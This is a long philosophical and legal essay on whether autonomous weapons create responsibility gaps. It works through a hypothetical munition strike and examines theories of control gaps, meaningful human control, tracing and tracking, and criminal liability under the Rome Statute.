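Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, and to cases where only deployment risks harm. Commanders in war often don't have such a choice. If the enemy tanks will shell a town unless somebody stops them, holding fire also risks civilian lives. The commander still controls who is at risk, and that seems enough to make her decision open to criticism, but judging it means comparing the risks of deploying the weapon with those of holding fire.

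It is also unclear what the commander is responsible for. The families in the example strike are asking about three deaths, but Himmelreich argues that she had control over a risk. A second commander might give the same order on the same evidence, and her munitions might encounter no lorries. If people deserve blame for the risks they take, the two commanders deserve the same amount, even though only the first has deaths to explain. Many people find that hard to accept. Autonomous weapons did not create this puzzle, though, because it is just as hard when two people drive equally drunk and one kills someone while the other gets home safely.

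Himmelreich does not claim that the commander is always to blame. He uses "responsible" in a broad sense that may involve no more than a duty to explain oneself and perhaps to apologise, and he sets aside the question of what the commander knew. To motivate his view, he cites a US Army regulation under which "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". This is responsibility in Hart's role sense, a duty that comes with the job. It leaves open whether a commander deserves blame when a subordinate goes wrong, which Himmelreich treats as a further, moral question. His argument shows that step 2 cannot support Sparrow's conclusion, but it does not establish that anyone is to blame.

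### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, they argue that nobody is to blame for some of the harms these machines cause, and that designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest, so no blame is missing in either case.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, explain why people nevertheless think they see a gap. One reason is that people move too quickly from "something terrible happened" to "blame is fitting". The agent may have had a justification or an excuse, or may be unable to bear blame at all, like a small child. People also overlook indirect blame. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when it crashes, but he is to blame for having got into it. Someone who sabotages another person's car may well be indirectly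 to blame for the accident that follows, even if they were not there.

This also answers the worry that companies or armies could use machines to escape blame. If someone deliberately sets up a machine to do wrong so that nobody will be to blame, that person is to blame for doing so.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but nobody can blame any human for it. On their view, if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

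The argument is valid, but it proves less than it appears to. It depends on using "fitting" so that it always implies a reason to act, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say they do. It does not apply to a more cautious definition, on which blame *seems* called for although nobody deserves it, because that involves no contradiction. The question is then whether the appearance is misleading, and their points about excuses and indirect blame help more to answer it than the appeal to incoherence does.

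In their view, the real defect is a control gap. A machine has one when it exercises less control than it should have, or less than it should imitate if it cannot understand moral reasons. They explain the shortfall in terms of risk. A drunk driver exposes others to a morally unacceptable level of danger, whereas a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes may have kept the danger within acceptable limits, however terrible the result. The limit can be stricter for machines than for people, because we forgive some human flaws that an engineer could remove from a machine.

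A control gap and harm can each occur without the other. In the example strike, whether there was a control gap depends on whether one wrong attack in 400 launches is acceptable. If it isn't, all 60 munitions had a control gap, including those that hit a tank and those that found nothing and destroyed themselves. If it is, there was no control gap, and the three deaths were a tragedy within the accepted limits.

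There are four ways to close a control gap. Two increase control. Engineers could in theory build a machine that really is a moral agent, or people could keep enough control to intervene when the machine goes wrong. The other two, safety barriers inside the machine and rules about where it may operate, reduce the danger so that less control is needed. One such rule would restrict the munitions to an area without public roads. This would make mistakes less deadly, although the software would be no better at telling lorries from tanks.

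Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a low error rate cannot turn a wrong into an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is no less to blame when she does something wrong. That is true of the employee, but she is a moral agent, and the wrong is hers whatever her record. The munition cannot do moral wrong, so the objection applies to the example strike only if some person did wrong, which is the point in dispute.

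A better objection is that a control gap can exist without anyone being to blame. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, if a machine has a control gap, the people who designed, built or licensed it must have failed in a duty and are in principle to blame for that. But the munition might have a flaw that no test could have revealed and that makes it attack one time in 20. The danger would clearly be unacceptable, yet nobody would have been careless. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that a danger counts as unacceptable only if somebody could have discovered it. The munition would then have no control gap even while it was attacking one time in 20, which is strange for a concept meant to guide safety work. It seems better to let a control gap exist without blame and to ask separately what the builders knew and what they should have found out.

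Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to find out who is to blame, and a control misalignment exists when control is wrongly distributed. Both can be serious. For example, if the developer had deleted its training records, investigators might never learn whether an engineer or a ministry official was at fault.

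Matthias and Sparrow, however, worried that there would be no culprit, not that the culprit would be hard to find. Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, explain the difference with a piece of chewing gum. If you step in it, whoever dropped it is to blame, but you will never find out who that was. In the alleged responsibility gap, there is nobody to find. Their example of a disaster with many contributors is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship had design faults. It was hard to say how much blame each person deserved, but several people deserved some. Veluwenkamp's revision gives investigators and engineers two useful concepts, but it does not settle whether there are harms for which nobody is to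 blame although somebody seems to be. A philosopher who believes in such harms could fairly object that Veluwenkamp is addressing a different question.

### The start button

The opposite mistake is to infer blame from control. In *The Start Button Problem*, Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that somebody must press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to work without it instead of halting. Calderonio argues that the factory is still only executing a program, because it can do nothing until a person starts it. He concludes that a relationship of control remains between such systems and the human who activates them, however adaptable the systems become.

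He then applies this to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. She could choose whether to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes. He writes that moral blame is therefore possible today in a case that seemed to create a responsibility gap twenty years ago.

Calderonio is right that a commander who can decline to launch has some control over whether anyone dies. But that control alone does not make the commander blameworthy. An air-defence officer who shoots down a missile over an empty farmhouse also has a choice and foresees the damage, and she does nothing wrong. If choice and foresight were enough for blame, every surgeon who loses a patient to a known complication would be to blame.

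Calderonio seems to notice the problem when he discusses the factory. If its improvised car causes harm, he says, attributing the outcome entirely to the person who pressed the button "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. In the commander's case, he says that mistakes were foreseeable. Both statements can be true, since a person may foresee that something will go wrong without foreseeing what. This general foresight removes one of the commander's excuses, but it does not show that she was wrong to launch the weapon.

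Calderonio locates control in the act of activation, which he describes as the last relevant exercise of will before the harm. In the example strike, the operator performed that act, but she entered correct settings on someone else's instructions and had no reason to doubt them. The ministry official who accepted the error rate did not activate the weapon. If the last human act determined who was to blame, blame would fall on the operator, even though she has the best excuse.

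Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reach the same conclusion by a different argument. In their view, nobody may act freely in society unless others can hold them to account for violating other people's rights. Machines cannot meet this condition, so a machine may act only by virtue of its user's freedom, and the user takes on responsibility before the machine starts. This argument avoids the claim that awareness of a risk is enough for blame, which their holiday example was meant to refute. But it works best as a proposal about who should bear the consequences. They recommend it partly because it would encourage careful use and push companies to build safer machines. Those are reasons to make users bear the consequences, and they would be equally good reasons if the user had done nothing wrong.

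### Hard cases and accidents

Those who argue that there is a responsibility gap can accept that commanders control risks, that someone is indirectly to blame for many harms, and that some harms are simply accidents. Their strongest examples are what Oimann calls hard cases, in which a weapon does harm although no human acted maliciously or carelessly.

Suppose the developer trained the software on good data, the ministry tested it thoroughly, and the commander had the roads watched and found them empty. A lorry then turns out of a farmyard in clear daylight. No attentive soldier would mistake it for a tank, but an odd pattern of shadow leads the software to classify it as armour. A pilot who made that mistake would have been grossly careless. However, a munition cannot be careless, and the developer, the ministry and the commander all took proper care.

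Families in this situation may not feel as they would if lightning had struck the lorry. Someone built the munition to kill, someone else sent it, and it singled out these three people. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* approaches responsibility gaps by considering how victims can make sense of what has happened to them. It gives an important role to reactive attitudes, the resentment and similar emotions that Strawson made central to responsibility. If the families are still angry after learning every fact, and there is nobody they can justly be angry with, that looks like a responsibility gap.

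One possible difference between this case and an accident is that a machine made the selection. Himmelreich builds this into the first condition of his definition of a responsibility gap, which is that the harm must come from a "merely minimal agent", something that can decide and act in a thin sense but cannot be responsible. He recognizes that this condition raises a difficulty, because animals are minimal agents too. If a well-trained guard dog with a careful owner bites a visitor for the first time, few people would conclude that there is a gap in our moral framework.

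Robillard thinks the idea of something between a tool and an agent is incoherent. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it is itself responsible. If it isn't, people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have acted differently, and anything they aren't responsible for is a genuine accident. In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman likewise argues against Sparrow that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for such killings.

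Sparrow answers this kind of dilemma with an intermediate case, the child soldier. Children make decisions, and their commanders do not fully control them, but they are too young to be responsible for what they do. When child armies kill civilians, Sparrow writes, nobody is responsible for the deaths. This is hard to believe. Most people would blame the men who armed the children, and would blame them more heavily than the commander of an adult unit that got out of hand. Sparrow could say that these men are to blame for sending the children and not for each killing. But then the men are still to blame for creating the danger that led to the deaths, even though they could not foresee each one.

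Another answer is that blame must be missing when a machine does something, because we would blame a human who did the same thing. This comparison is Himmelreich's third condition, and Sparrow relies on it when he says that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it the anthropomorphic mistake. They argue that if the weapon lacks moral agency, we should compare it with a young child, whom nobody would blame.

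The comparison also gives different results in different cases. In the example strike as originally told, we cannot tell whether a human pilot would have been at fault. Perhaps the lorry was hard to tell from an armoured vehicle at that distance, and a careful pilot would have made the same mistake. If so, Himmelreich's third condition fails, and the strike does not count as a gap. The farmyard case meets the condition, because only a careless human pilot could have made that error. But we would blame that pilot for his carelessness, and in the farmyard case nobody was careless, so no blame is missing.

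Perhaps the difference is that people knew in advance that some such deaths would come. With 600 launches planned, the ministry could expect one or two wrong attacks. That distinguishes the case from an unforeseeable accident such as a lightning strike, but not from artillery, fast ambulances or road building, where officials also accept deaths among people they will never meet. If officials were justified in accepting the deaths, they owe the families an explanation and perhaps compensation. If they were not, the families are right to be angry with them.

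The most promising kind of responsibility gap may be a shortfall in the amount of blame. Suppose the developer's engineers were slightly too optimistic about their data, the ministry ended its tests a week early, and the commander chose a box a little larger than she needed. Each deserves mild reproach, but three people are dead, and the reproaches together do not seem to match that harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention that one could define responsibility gaps by degrees, as cases where the available blame falls short of the severity of the event. Such cases surely exist, but any large organisation can produce them without a machine. It is also not obvious that blame should match the harm, since a lorry driver who kills a whole family through a tiny lapse is not necessarily a terrible person.

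So the defenders have a real feeling to explain but no agreed account of what makes it correct. The families' lasting anger would count for more with someone who thinks that appropriate reactions settle who is responsible, but that person would still have to show that the anger is appropriate. People usually drop their resentment when they learn that nobody wronged them. If the families in the farmyard case do not, they may be grieving, or they may have noticed a fault that the story left out, for instance that the ministry could have bought a munition with a recall signal.

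### From "nobody is to blame" to "armies may not use it"

Even if some hard cases do leave a gap, Sparrow's conclusion also depends on step 6, the principle that an army may use a weapon only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes. He gives several reasons for this principle. Respect for the enemy requires that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths", because otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their grieving relatives are "entitled to an answer as to why they died". And if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody could be prosecuted, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

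These are serious reasons, but they concern different things. Prosecution is a matter of accountability, and giving the relatives an answer is a matter of answerability. Accepting responsibility for a death is different from both, because people can do it without being to blame. A soldier who shoots an enemy in a fair fight can accept responsibility for the killing, though on the usual view of war he has done nothing wrong. If step 6 required somebody to deserve blame for every death, it would rule out every lawful killing in war. Step 6 must therefore require something weaker, but then it no longer connects with step 5, which is only the claim that nobody deserves blame.

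Even if Sparrow restricted the principle to wrongful deaths, careful soldiers would still kill the wrong people through reasonable mistakes. He allows for such accidents by saying that a weapon violates the principle only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. Artillery passes this test because the officer who decides to fire accepts the risk of stray shells. The commander in the example strike also accepted a risk of stray munitions. If the officer's decision is enough to make artillery permissible, Sparrow needs a further reason why the commander's decision is not enough here.

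A state could still have good grounds for banning the munition. It might decide that one wrong attack in 400 launches is too many, even if somebody were to blame for each wrong attack.

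## Definitions of human control that already contain responsibility

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In its later wording, humans should "remain in control of, and thus morally responsible for" decisions about lethal force. The words "and thus" imply that responsibility follows from control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that policy-makers and engineers still lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and offered one. Many philosophers and engineers now use this theory, but it ties control to responsibility so closely that responsibility may follow from control by definition.

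### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the theory of moral responsibility in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The theory holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had guidance control over it.

The process that led to her decision must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic may see that somebody in the street needs his help, agree that he ought to go out, and still be unable to.

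The process by which a person decides must also be her own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own way of deciding, so she can't shift responsibility to it. Someone who acts after being brainwashed doesn't meet this condition.

Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, call the power to bring about a different result regulative control. Guidance control does not require this power. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, a learner driver turns right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have made the car go right if the learner had not. The learner guided the car, although she could not have made it go left.

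Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act. They replace the single mind in the original theory with the software, operator, commander and engineers taken together. In their version, the demand for responsiveness becomes a condition called tracking, and the demand for ownership becomes one called tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A weapon meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a method tracks a fact only if it would have given a different answer had the fact been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but relied on the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon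 has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the commander has a new reason to spare a vehicle, the weapon's behaviour should change accordingly.

They allow that a system based on probabilities can meet the tracking condition, given a reasonable threshold of reliability. One misread lorry therefore doesn't show that the munition in the example strike fails to track. That depends on whether one wrong attack in 400 launches is an acceptable error rate. If it is, the munition may have been under meaningful human control even when it hit the lorry.

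Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon underst, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame her for its effects. The idea is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to his decision to drink. With a weapon, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the user. A pilot should check before take-off that his collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to, but he relies on engineers and inspectors, and they may be the ones at fault.

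Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders today would pass. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including whether it can operate lawfully in that particular terrain, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. A regulation that requires her to know all this does not ensure that she does.

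Two variants of the example strike show how one condition can be met without the other. In one, the software errs once in 10,000 launches and otherwise spares civilian traffic, as the commander would wish. The engineers know which kind of light confuses the software, but they assume that the army is responsible for how it is used. The commander knows that people will blame her for a wrong attack, but after half a day's training she believes that the software cannot make one. The tracking condition is met, but the tracing condition is not, because nobody has both kinds of understanding that it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

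That conclusion is premature, because the engineers could have asked what the army had been told, and somebody decided that half a day was enough. The definition also only requires a person to be *in a position* to understand, and these engineers probably were. Tracing clearly fails only if, for example, the engineers wrote the software to count motorway traffic and never learned that anyone had put it into a weapon.

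In the other variant, the munition attacks any large, warm vehicle. The commander knows this from studying the tests, and she knows that the families of any victims could rightly blame her. She would prefer to spare lorries, but the munition cannot respond to that preference, and she launches it over open roads without any pressing need. The tracing condition is met but the tracking condition is not, so she is plainly to blame even though the munition is not under meaningful human control.

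A callous commander poses a problem for the tracking condition. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon meets the condition because it serves her bad reasons. So the same munition would meet the condition if its commander didn't care about lorries, but not if she did.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, addresses this problem by distinguishing motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. A drug addict acts on her desires but cannot act on her good reasons to stop, which is why theories of guidance control deny that she is in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that a weapon should track normative reasons. The munition does not track these reasons under either commander. But the callous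 commander is still to blame for what the munition does, so people can deserve blame for the effects of a weapon that does not track them.

Tracking also does not always help to identify who is responsible. The fact that an attack would kill civilians is a reason against it for the operator, the commander and the engineers alike. A munition that responds to this fact responds to a reason they all share, so its response does not indicate which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp therefore prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a restatement of the framework, accepts this objection to any version that bases responsibility on tracking alone.

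### The circularity problem

Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as the kind of control over a system that makes a person morally responsible. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes a similar usage, in which people are said to have meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with an AI system. If control is defined in this way, the claim that it secures responsibility is true by definition.

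Suppose a treaty permits only weapons under meaningful human control, and a diplomat defends it on the ground that such control secures responsibility. If the definition of control already includes responsibility, an inspector deciding whether the munition in the example strike complies must first establish that somebody would be responsible for a wrong attack. Once she has done so, she learns nothing more by finding that the munition is under control. The diplomat's argument is therefore circular, because it defends a requirement of responsibility on the ground that meeting it secures responsibility.

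The definition by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is only partly circular. An examiner could test whether an officer understands a weapon's limits without taking any view about blame. But the officer must also understand that others may *legitimately* react to her, and she can understand this only if it is true. A later formulation by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio is more circular, because it requires someone "appreciating their own moral responsibility for its behaviour", and people can't appreciate a responsibility they don't have.

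Kozlovski (2025) quotes that formulation in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* and adds that naming a safety driver as the responsible person is not enough to achieve tracing, because the driver must also have the training and the technical means to act on the responsibility. This requirement sensibly protects against scapegoating. It also means that nobody can use tracing as evidence of responsibility without separately checking that the conditions for responsibility hold.

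A definition of control can also include accountability. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists it as one of five facets of control, along with awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, and predictability. A lawyer who adopts that list cannot then cite control as an independent reason to expect accountability.

Defenders can reply that the definition sets a target for design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were not answering this objection, but they did want requirements that engineers and policy-makers could work towards. Similarly, a safe bridge can be defined as one that carries its expected load without collapsing. That definition doesn't explain why safe bridges stay up, but an engineer needs it before she can choose the steel. *Meaningful human control* (2021) also treats tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements, and looks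 for properties of a system that would help meet them.

Research on driving applies this target. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of sharing control between driver and car, and looks for measurable behaviour that accompanies the driver's sense of being in control. It says that designers should specify the conditions within which a car can follow human reasons, and arrange for it to hand control back properly when it leaves those conditions. By this standard, the munition in the example strike is defective because it cannot hand back control when traffic enters the box.

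The reply successfully defends the definition, but it doesn't solve the diplomat's problem. A rule needs a reason to pursue its aim and evidence that the features it requires will achieve that aim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a good reason when they say that tracing puts people in place who are able and motivated to prevent harm. That would be worth having even if nobody ever blamed anyone. The evidence has to come from trials and experience, including evidence on whether commanders know when the software fails after a week's training, and whether officers who rely on computers come to feel less responsible, as some researchers think. A driver's sense of control also doesn't show that it would be fair to blame him.

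### Control as a power to limit, intervene or abort

Other definitions don't mention responsibility. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1984 that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A child can control a toy car in this sense. The operator in the example strike has this kind of control over the munition only until she launches it.

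People who prefer definitions of this kind still disagree about which powers matter. According to Devitt, the ICRC wants effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that limits set before launch can be enough, even if nobody can watch the weapon or call it back. His example is a smart thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. It keeps his office comfortable for him, so on a day when he wears a thick sweater, it makes the room too cold for a visitor with a medical condition. Wood says that he controlled the thermostat all along and that he failed the visitor, perhaps by forgetting about him.

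The table shows what three such powers can establish about the operator or commander.

| Power | What she could have done | What blame still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| To set limits before launch | Made a wrong attack less likely | Whether the limits were reasonable, given what she knew or should have known |
| To intervene during the search | Steered the munition away from this lorry | What she could see and how long she had |
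| To abort | Ended the flight, letting any real tank go | The same, and what the tank would have done |

The power to abort an attack may be of little use in practice. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues point out in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that a drone pilot may have to decide in a split second. If the munition dives from 300 metres at 60 metres a second, the operator has five seconds to notice a lorry and press a button. She might manage it while watching one screen, but is unlikely to with twenty.

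Under definitions like these, "control secures responsibility" is a claim about the world, and it is false. A commander can set sensible limits, do nothing wrong, and still lose a lorry to bad luck. Wood infers from such limits that the people who deploy a weapon keep the necessary moral and legal responsibility. The limits do show whose decision the deployment was. But in Wood's thermostat story, the person is open to criticism because he forgot the visitor.

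Having less control over a weapon can even make someone more blameworthy. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that control comes in degrees and that a weapon's unpredictability reduces control without necessarily removing it. He also argues that leaders who deploy a weapon they know to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it causes. If the ministry chose a munition without a recall signal merely to save money, its weak control over the flight is one reason to blame it.

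### Before, during and after use

In 2021, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum proposed an oversight framework that separates these powers by time. It has three phases (before, during and after a weapon's use) and three layers (the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern them). What follows applies the framework to the example strike, with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use.

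| Layer | Before launch | During the search | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Target settings and search box | The software compares images with its target description | Damage assessment |
| People | Rules of engagement | Nothing, since the operator can neither watch nor recall | Report on the strike, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| Institutions | Mandate for the mission | No independent body monitors the munition | Evaluation for parliament |

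The middle column contains the two gaps that Verdiesen and her co-authors found for autonomous weapons. While the weapon searches, nobody controls its particular actions and no independent institution oversees its use. Neither gap removes the instruments in the right-hand column, so the prosecutor can still read the report and parliament can still question the minister. In the framework, however, the lack of independent monitoring during the search leaves a review body with less to check the army's account against.

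Verdiesen and her co-authors adopt Mark Bovens's view that accountability is a form of control, and they call the measures after use "ex post control". This is reasonable if the aim is to influence the next mission. A parliament that dislikes the evaluation can demand tighter limits, although Verdiesen and her co-authors found that such reviews often fail to feed into the next mandate. But no hearing can direct or prevent a strike that has already happened. Someone who counts the hearing as control over that strike could report that the munition was under control in two of three phases, before and after use, even though nobody could have stopped it during the search.

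### How much control fair blame needs

Van de Poel and Sand endorse the principle that people are blameworthy only for things within their control, and take guidance control as the minimum required. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is to blame for a particular consequence only if she had guidance control over her act and one could reasonably expect her to believe that the consequence will *or may* result.

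Under Himmelreich's stricter test, the commander in the example strike had control over a risk but not over the burning of the lorry. Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, she arguably had guidance control over the deaths too, since she chose to launch and knew that a civilian vehicle might be hit. But such control does not make her blameworthy if the launch was justified.

The principle must not require that a person could have prevented the harm alone. In a case by Gunnar Björnsson that van de Poel and Sand discuss, three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and any two doses are enough to poison it. None of them could have saved the lake by holding back, but all three seem responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, that the person's act would have made the difference in at least one possible scenario. The same pattern can occur in a weapons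 programme if the engineers, the ministry and the commander each skip a check, and any two omissions are enough to lead to the lorry's destruction.

A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control, at some time and alone or with others, over whether the harm or the risk of it came about. She must also have been able to foresee the danger, have acted wrongly, and have no adequate excuse. A rule that requires a video link and a recall signal can therefore make it fair to blame an operator who sees a lorry on her screen and does not recall the weapon, but it gives no ground for blaming her if the picture arrives too late for her to act.

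Demands for an explanation or for help require less. As with Duff's damaged car, a person can be asked for an explanation before anyone has found them at fault. Van de Poel and Sand add that reasonably suspecting that the person had control is enough to justify asking, even if it turns out they had none. A duty to help may not depend on past control at all. For example, someone who slaps you during a seizure and hurts you badly should call a doctor once he has recovered.

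## Does the lack of a guilty individual mean a lack of accountability?

People who did nothing wrong can have a duty to explain or to help, but a court should convict only the guilty. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, argues that if a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, courts could rarely convict anyone and civil lawsuits would seldom succeed. It calls this an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no institution can sanction anyone or obtain redress, and asks states to ban the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeats most of this argument in support of a treaty.

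### Four possible defendants

The weapon cannot be a defendant because it has no intentions and international courts try only human beings. Human Rights Watch therefore considers the people involved with it.

The operator is liable if she uses the weapon to commit a crime, as she would be with a rifle, but not if it attacks civilians in a way she neither intended nor foresaw. Even if she meant to kill them, she might be hard to convict, because she and the programmers both gave the weapon instructions, and each can blame the other.

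The commander could in theory be liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to treating the weapon as a subordinate, the main one being that a machine cannot commit a crime.

Programmers and manufacturers are criminally liable on the same terms as the operator, but they may know less than she does about where the weapon will be used. The 2025 report adds that they have little control over a weapon after its sale, so holding them liable would often be unfair. It also raises the concern that operators would use autonomous weapons more freely in dangerous situations if they expected the makers to be blamed. The remaining option is to sue for damages, but in the United States immunities block most such suits.

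### Intent and knowledge in the example strike

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and a few other grave offences. Its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute* (1998), lists the war crimes in article 8. The one closest to the example strike is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 sets out the default mens rea, which is intent and knowledge. The accused intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

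The operator meant to attack tanks. At most, she knew of a 0.25 per cent chance that the munition would attack something else, which is very different from knowing that it would. Over 600 launches, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 78 per cent, so a commander who approved them would know only that a wrong attack was likely. Over 3,000 launches, the chance is above 99.9 per cent, and a commander who had read the test results could hardly deny knowing that the munitions would hit some civilian vehicle.

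Even then, she would probably not be guilty of attacking civilians. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo cites a 2008 decision of the court and notes that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. On that reading, the accused must have aimed at civilians, but the commander aimed at tanks. Under Article 8, it is a separate crime to attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. With 3,000 launches and three deaths per wrong attack, the commander should expect 22 or 23 civilian deaths. Whether that is clearly excessive depends on what the tanks would otherwise have done.

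Human Rights Watch uses "criminal act" to mean only the outward part of a crime, whatever anyone intended, and then warns of criminal acts for which nobody could be held responsible. This wording makes the legal position sound worse than it is, because it can suggest that crimes will go unpunished. A crime also requires a mental element, which is missing in the example strike, so on the facts given the strike is not a war crime.

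### Where recklessness would change the result

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. According to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), recklessness is sometimes enough for a conviction under customary international law, but under the Rome Statute it is enough only when the separate rules on commanders apply.

Suppose the munitions have already hit two lorries this week. The commander has read both reports and knows that the harvest has filled the roads with traffic. A reconnaissance aircraft could check the target area in an hour, and the enemy tanks are not moving. She launches without checking because she wants to finish early. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute she would probably be acquitted, since she knew only that the munitions might hit the wrong target, but a court that accepted recklessness could convict her.

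A recklessness standard would make less difference on the original facts, because the operator took only a tiny risk and the commander's risk may have been justified. A lower mental standard makes it possible to punish some bad decisions, but it does not guarantee that somebody can be punished after every wrong attack.

Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) raises an objection to counting recklessness as intent. The law of armed conflict permits some attacks on military targets even when the attacker knows that nearby civilians will die. Under the lower standard, a prosecutor could treat every such attack as an intentional attack on civilians, because knowing that people will die is worse than risking it.

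A narrower rule could avoid this problem by punishing only recklessness about what is being attacked. The impatient commander is reckless in this way because she takes the risk that her munitions will attack lorries instead of tanks. An officer who bombs a barracks, knowing that the blast will kill a baker next door, is in no doubt about the target. A state could make the commander's conduct a crime and still allow the attack on the barracks, if it judged the baker's death proportionate. The rule would need careful wording, because the commander never had any belief about the particular lorry that her munition selected.

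### A programmer who knew

Heller argues that having many people involved can make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs the guilty knowledge. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer had discovered it in testing. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

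That is less certain than he suggests. A person can normally be an accessory only to somebody else's crime, and the officer committed none. The prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime himself, using the officer as an unwitting instrument. But she would have to prove that the programmer intended an attack on people who were not lawful targets, and knowing about a weakness in the software may fall well short of intending such an attack.

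Heller's argument about evidence is more convincing. He expects that if somebody deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, the order or the programming will leave a trace in the weapon's system. He also points out that an operator can hardly plead ignorance if she keeps using a weapon that has already behaved unpredictably.

### Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than the standard in article 30, which makes article 28 attractive to anyone seeking an individual to prosecute.

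The doctrine of command responsibility does not apply to the example strike. The operator is the commander's subordinate, but she committed no crime. The munition cannot commit a crime, and it is no more a subordinate than an artillery shell is. The doctrine would apply if the operator had deliberately drawn the search box around a column of refugees and the commander had found out and done nothing.

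The other three obstacles that Human Rights Watch identifies matter only if the law treats the munition as a soldier. One concerns the commander's knowledge. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. For the example strike, the answer seems to be yes, because all 60 munitions run the same software. Once one munition misidentifies a lorry, the commander has been warned about the others.

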